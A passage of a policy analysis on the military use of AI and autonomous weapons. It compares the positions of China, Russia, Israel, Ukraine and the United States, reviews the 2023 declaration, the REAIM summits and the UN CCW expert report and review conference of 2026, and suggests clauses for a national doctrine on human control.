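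By contrast, Sam Bresnick of CSET found in a 2024 study of Chinese-language journal articles that military scholars worried AI systems were unreliable, hard to understand and open to attack. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army also makes it harder to let machines act on their own. Chinese military newspapers have complained for about a decade that some officers cannot assess a situation or make an operational decision. A leadership that distrusts its junior officers might use software to replace their judgment, or to let senior officers supervise them more closely. These articles are debates among scholars and officers, so they don't show which course the army has chosen.

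### Russia

Russia has told the UN talks that its defence ministry approved a concept for AI-enabled weapons in 2022, but no full public text is known. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

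Russia also described human control as an important way to ensure that such weapons comply with the law, but it wants each state to choose the form of that control. A state could then count either an officer's approval of each target or a general's decision to send a thousand munitions into a district for a week as human control. An inspector from another country would have no standard for rejecting either.

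Much of what outsiders know about the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, comes from Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage. They can identify the processor and camera this way, and perhaps the software, but they can learn much less about what Russian commanders tell their units to do.

Human control would not be enough to protect civilians from Russian drones. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians in the Kherson region with short-range drones. The drones' operators could see their victims on live video.

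### Israel

After the press reports about Lavender in April 2024, the Israeli army said that it did not use AI to identify militants and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and in the army's own restrictions.

On paper, this rule is stronger than any in the American directive, which does not cover software that recommends targets. But the army has not published the directives, and its statement did not give a minimum review time or explain what counts as an independent examination. An analyst might satisfy the rule by checking a second database, even if the information in both databases came from the same informant.

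Israeli diplomats have argued at the UN talks that people exercise human judgment throughout a weapon's life, including during design and testing. This view would allow weapons such as the Harpy, which hunts radars by itself. Israel attended the first international summit on responsible military AI, in February 2023, but did not sign its closing statement.

### Ukraine

Ukraine turned to autonomy largely because many of its small attack drones lost radio contact in the last few hundred metres of flight, when the pilots, who steer by live video, needed it most. The signal often weakens as a drone descends, because hills and buildings block it, and Russian jammers near the target can overwhelm what remains.

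Ukrainian engineers fitted drones with a cheap computer that recognises shapes in the video. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the computer then steers the drone into it even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from about seven to about 1.3.

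The operator still chooses the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. But the operator can't call off the attack once the link fails. If that happens 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h takes another 18 seconds to reach it. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid this problem because jammers can't affect the cable, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

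In 2023 the maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist that the drone had found and attacked targets by itself on a small scale. The same year Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called fully autonomous drones a logical next step. It is not publicly known which commanders may authorise such attacks, or within what limits.

### Do rivals accept less human control?

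American officers and officials often argue that China and Russia will let machines decide more than the United States would. Retired Lieutenant General Coffman, for example, claims that adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically. The V2U, the Chinese articles about combat becoming too fast for human decisions, and Russia's resistance to any new restriction all support this view.

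But the American directive does not require a human in the loop, and the United States took much the same position as Russia in the UN talks of 2026. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Ukraine, which the United States has armed, has developed some of the same autonomy as Russia, also in response to jamming.

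In the war in Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine both let machines finish attacks when communication links fail. Russia has reportedly fielded at least one drone that can choose its own target, but it is uncertain whether Russian commanders routinely use it that way. There is no combat evidence for China, and its official position differs from what its military journals say. Nobody outside these governments can say with confidence that China's orders allow less human control than American ones.

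### Loosening the rules when an enemy does

Some drafters may still want a clause that permits more autonomy once an enemy uses it. Such a clause would be hard to apply because a drone that chose its own target looks much like one whose pilot marked the target a few seconds before impact.

Suppose analysts study 100 enemy drone attacks, and in 20 of them the drone chose the target. The analysts flag 16 of those 20 as autonomous, but they also wrongly flag 24 of the other 80, or 30%. Only 16 of the 40 flagged attacks were autonomous, so 60% of the analysts' reports of autonomous attacks are wrong. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever autonomous attacks are a minority and hard to tell apart from the rest.

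The danger grows if both sides have such a clause. If each has a 10% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has loosened its rules, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within a year is 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92%. If the mistaken side then loosened its own rules, the other could respond to that real change, and neither would have an obvious time to restore its earlier rules.

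An enemy's use of autonomous weapons doesn't make a force's own weapons better at telling a launcher from a bus. It also doesn't release the force from its duties to civilians, which apply however the enemy behaves.

What an enemy can change is military need. If it attacks with swarms that arrive in seconds, a defender may need automatic fire against incoming drones. If it jams every link, the attacker may need munitions that can finish an approved attack alone. A commander can measure both conditions without guessing how the enemy's software works. A clause might read:

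> An enemy's use of autonomous weapons is not in itself a reason to relax these rules. A commander may request wider autonomy for a named weapon if jamming has defeated more than half of its approved attacks in the past seven days and no available weapon with a working link can do the task. In the request, the commander must first consider letting the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. Any wider authority needs the approvals required for an autonomous weapon and expires after 72 hours.

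The third sentence reflects Ukraine's experience, where most of the reported gain came from steering a drone to a target its pilot had already picked. The drawback is that a force has to suffer a week of failed attacks before it can act. A state that expects heavy jamming could shorten the delay by testing and approving the wider mode before a war, so that only the decision to activate it remains.

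### The 2023 declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states undertake to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, train operators to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

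Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, but the declaration also covers decision-support software. To follow the declaration, the United States would have to arrange senior oversight for programs such as Maven, which the directive probably doesn't cover. The revised text dropped a useful commitment from the February version to keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

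A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has produced broader texts with declining support from the major powers:

- The Hague, February 2023: more than 50 states, including the United States and China, signed a general call to action.
- Seoul, September 2024: about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which restored the nuclear commitment. China did not endorse it.
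- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The dilemma applies more to limits on weapons than to much of what the summits propose, because a force that tests its software or records who approved a strike usually benefits whether or not its enemy does the same.

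### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They did not specify whether the instrument would be binding.

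The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who wrote and revised a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), used the standard "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like Britain's similar phrase, it allows the form of control to vary with the weapon, the target and the surroundings. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the standard meant, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025).

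In January 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that most observers welcomed the revised draft but found weaknesses in it. The draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training but did not require them. It let states keep some weapons that could not comply with the law, for training and for developing countermeasures, and it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

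The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the agreed description of such a system. The description covers any weapons and other technical components that, working together, can identify, choose and attack a target with lethal results without an operator intervening.

Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript of that session, the test depends on what a system can do, and the group had rejected tests based on its purpose or main function. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category, such as all tanks, and it picks the objects to attack,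 the description covers that system.

The last two points closely match the American rule on target groups, but the capability test differs from American practice. Anduril's Altius drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive if an operator picks each target, but it would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under the UN description because it can complete a mission by itself.

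Sari argues that the description may be too wide. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any sensor might pass a target to any launcher, it could be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon, and some parts that are not weapons might need a legal review. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

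This breadth is partly an advantage for a drafter, because it could bring in targeting software that the American directive omits. But a tool that only sends recommendations to an officer would still not be covered unless the network could also fire without the officer.

### What the experts removed

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the September meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The report also requires that people can understand a system's use and likely effects, and it contains measures to reduce risk at each stage of the system's life and provisions on accountability.

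Delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment" instead of the draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Read literally, the new word order does not specify whether the control has to be human. On 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that, in its view, the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which also summarises the Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian delegates removed several safeguards during about 15 hours of changes in a closed meeting at the end of the negotiations. The deleted provisions would have required systems to work predictably and reliably, states to consider ethics, and a person to review AI-selected targets before a strike. Each of the two countries had around ten lawyers,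 and smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and several governments' public statements support parts of the account.

Brazil told the September meeting that the report omitted references to reliability, predictability and traceability that had appeared in every earlier draft. It also regretted that the text did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on testing and bias, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

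Brazil's criticism shows a weakness in the case for relying on existing law. If the law already bans weapons with unpredictable effects, states should have no reason to oppose restating the ban. The American delegation replied, in effect, that the group had not had enough time to agree on how existing rules apply or on which changes to a system should require a new review. That is a fair point about modified software, on which lawyers disagree. It is less persuasive about human review of targets, a requirement that is easy to understand and that the American directive does not contain either.

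Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. During the conference, it raised its count to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this total includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty.

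| Position before or during the conference | States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led; many others agreed | The law of war was not written for automated targeting, and national interpretations may diverge |
| Prefer a treaty, but flexible on the next step | Switzerland, France | A mandate has to win consensus |
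| Continue the talks without pressing for a treaty | India, Singapore | Technology changes fast, and a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little |
| Against a treaty mandate | United States, Russia, Turkey | Voluntary norms or existing law are enough |

China's position is hard to determine. It supported more rules on new weapons technology and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but these statements committed it to very little.

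*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty supporter's account of the closed talks, describes how the proposed text weakened over five days. It started as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

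The experts have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The group is moving from listing elements to writing an instrument, but any state can still block a treaty at the end.

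Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Other groups of states did this when they agreed bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties changed the policies of many armies, but several countries near Russia have since left the mine ban because they felt threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure. Even without the states that build the weapons, it could still bind dozens of buyers, so Singapore's warning that it would be ineffective without those states is probably too strong.

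### What these texts would add to a national doctrine

A government doesn't have to wait for 2028 to use what states have already written.

| Text | Standing | What a drafter could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment by nearly 60 states | Senior oversight of high-consequence decision-support software as well as weapons |
| Summit texts, 2023 to 2026 | Political commitments, with fewer signatures in 2026 | Human control of actions critical to nuclear decisions |
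| Experts' report, September 2026 | Agreed by consensus but not binding | A definition based on what a weapon can do, and a duty to understand its likely effects before use |
| Instrument due by 2028 | Unwritten, with its legal form undecided | Nothing yet |

Suppose a state is drafting rules for a loitering munition that can hunt rocket launchers alone but normally waits for an operator to pick one. A rule based on intended use could exempt the munition from the reviews for autonomous weapons. Under the experts' definition, the munition would need those reviews because it has an autonomous mode. The reviews take time and money, but they ensure that testers and lawyers have examined the weapon before a commander activates that mode under pressure.

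The duty to understand effects needs more detail before an inspector can use it. A doctrine could require the service to state how often the munition picks the wrong object in each kind of terrain and weather it has tested, and forbid its use in untested conditions. That would also restore much of what the negotiators removed on predictability and reliability.

Drafters can also use the safeguards deleted in Geneva, because a state can adopt them for its own forces without anyone else's consent. The most valuable is human review of targets that AI selects. A state that wants automatic missile defence can exempt fire against incoming weapons and require review for everything else.

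The doctrine should set a review for early 2029, when the experts' instrument will probably be available. If the instrument is binding and the state joins it, lawyers will have to compare it with the national rules clause by clause. If it is voluntary, the state can keep any stricter rules of its own.
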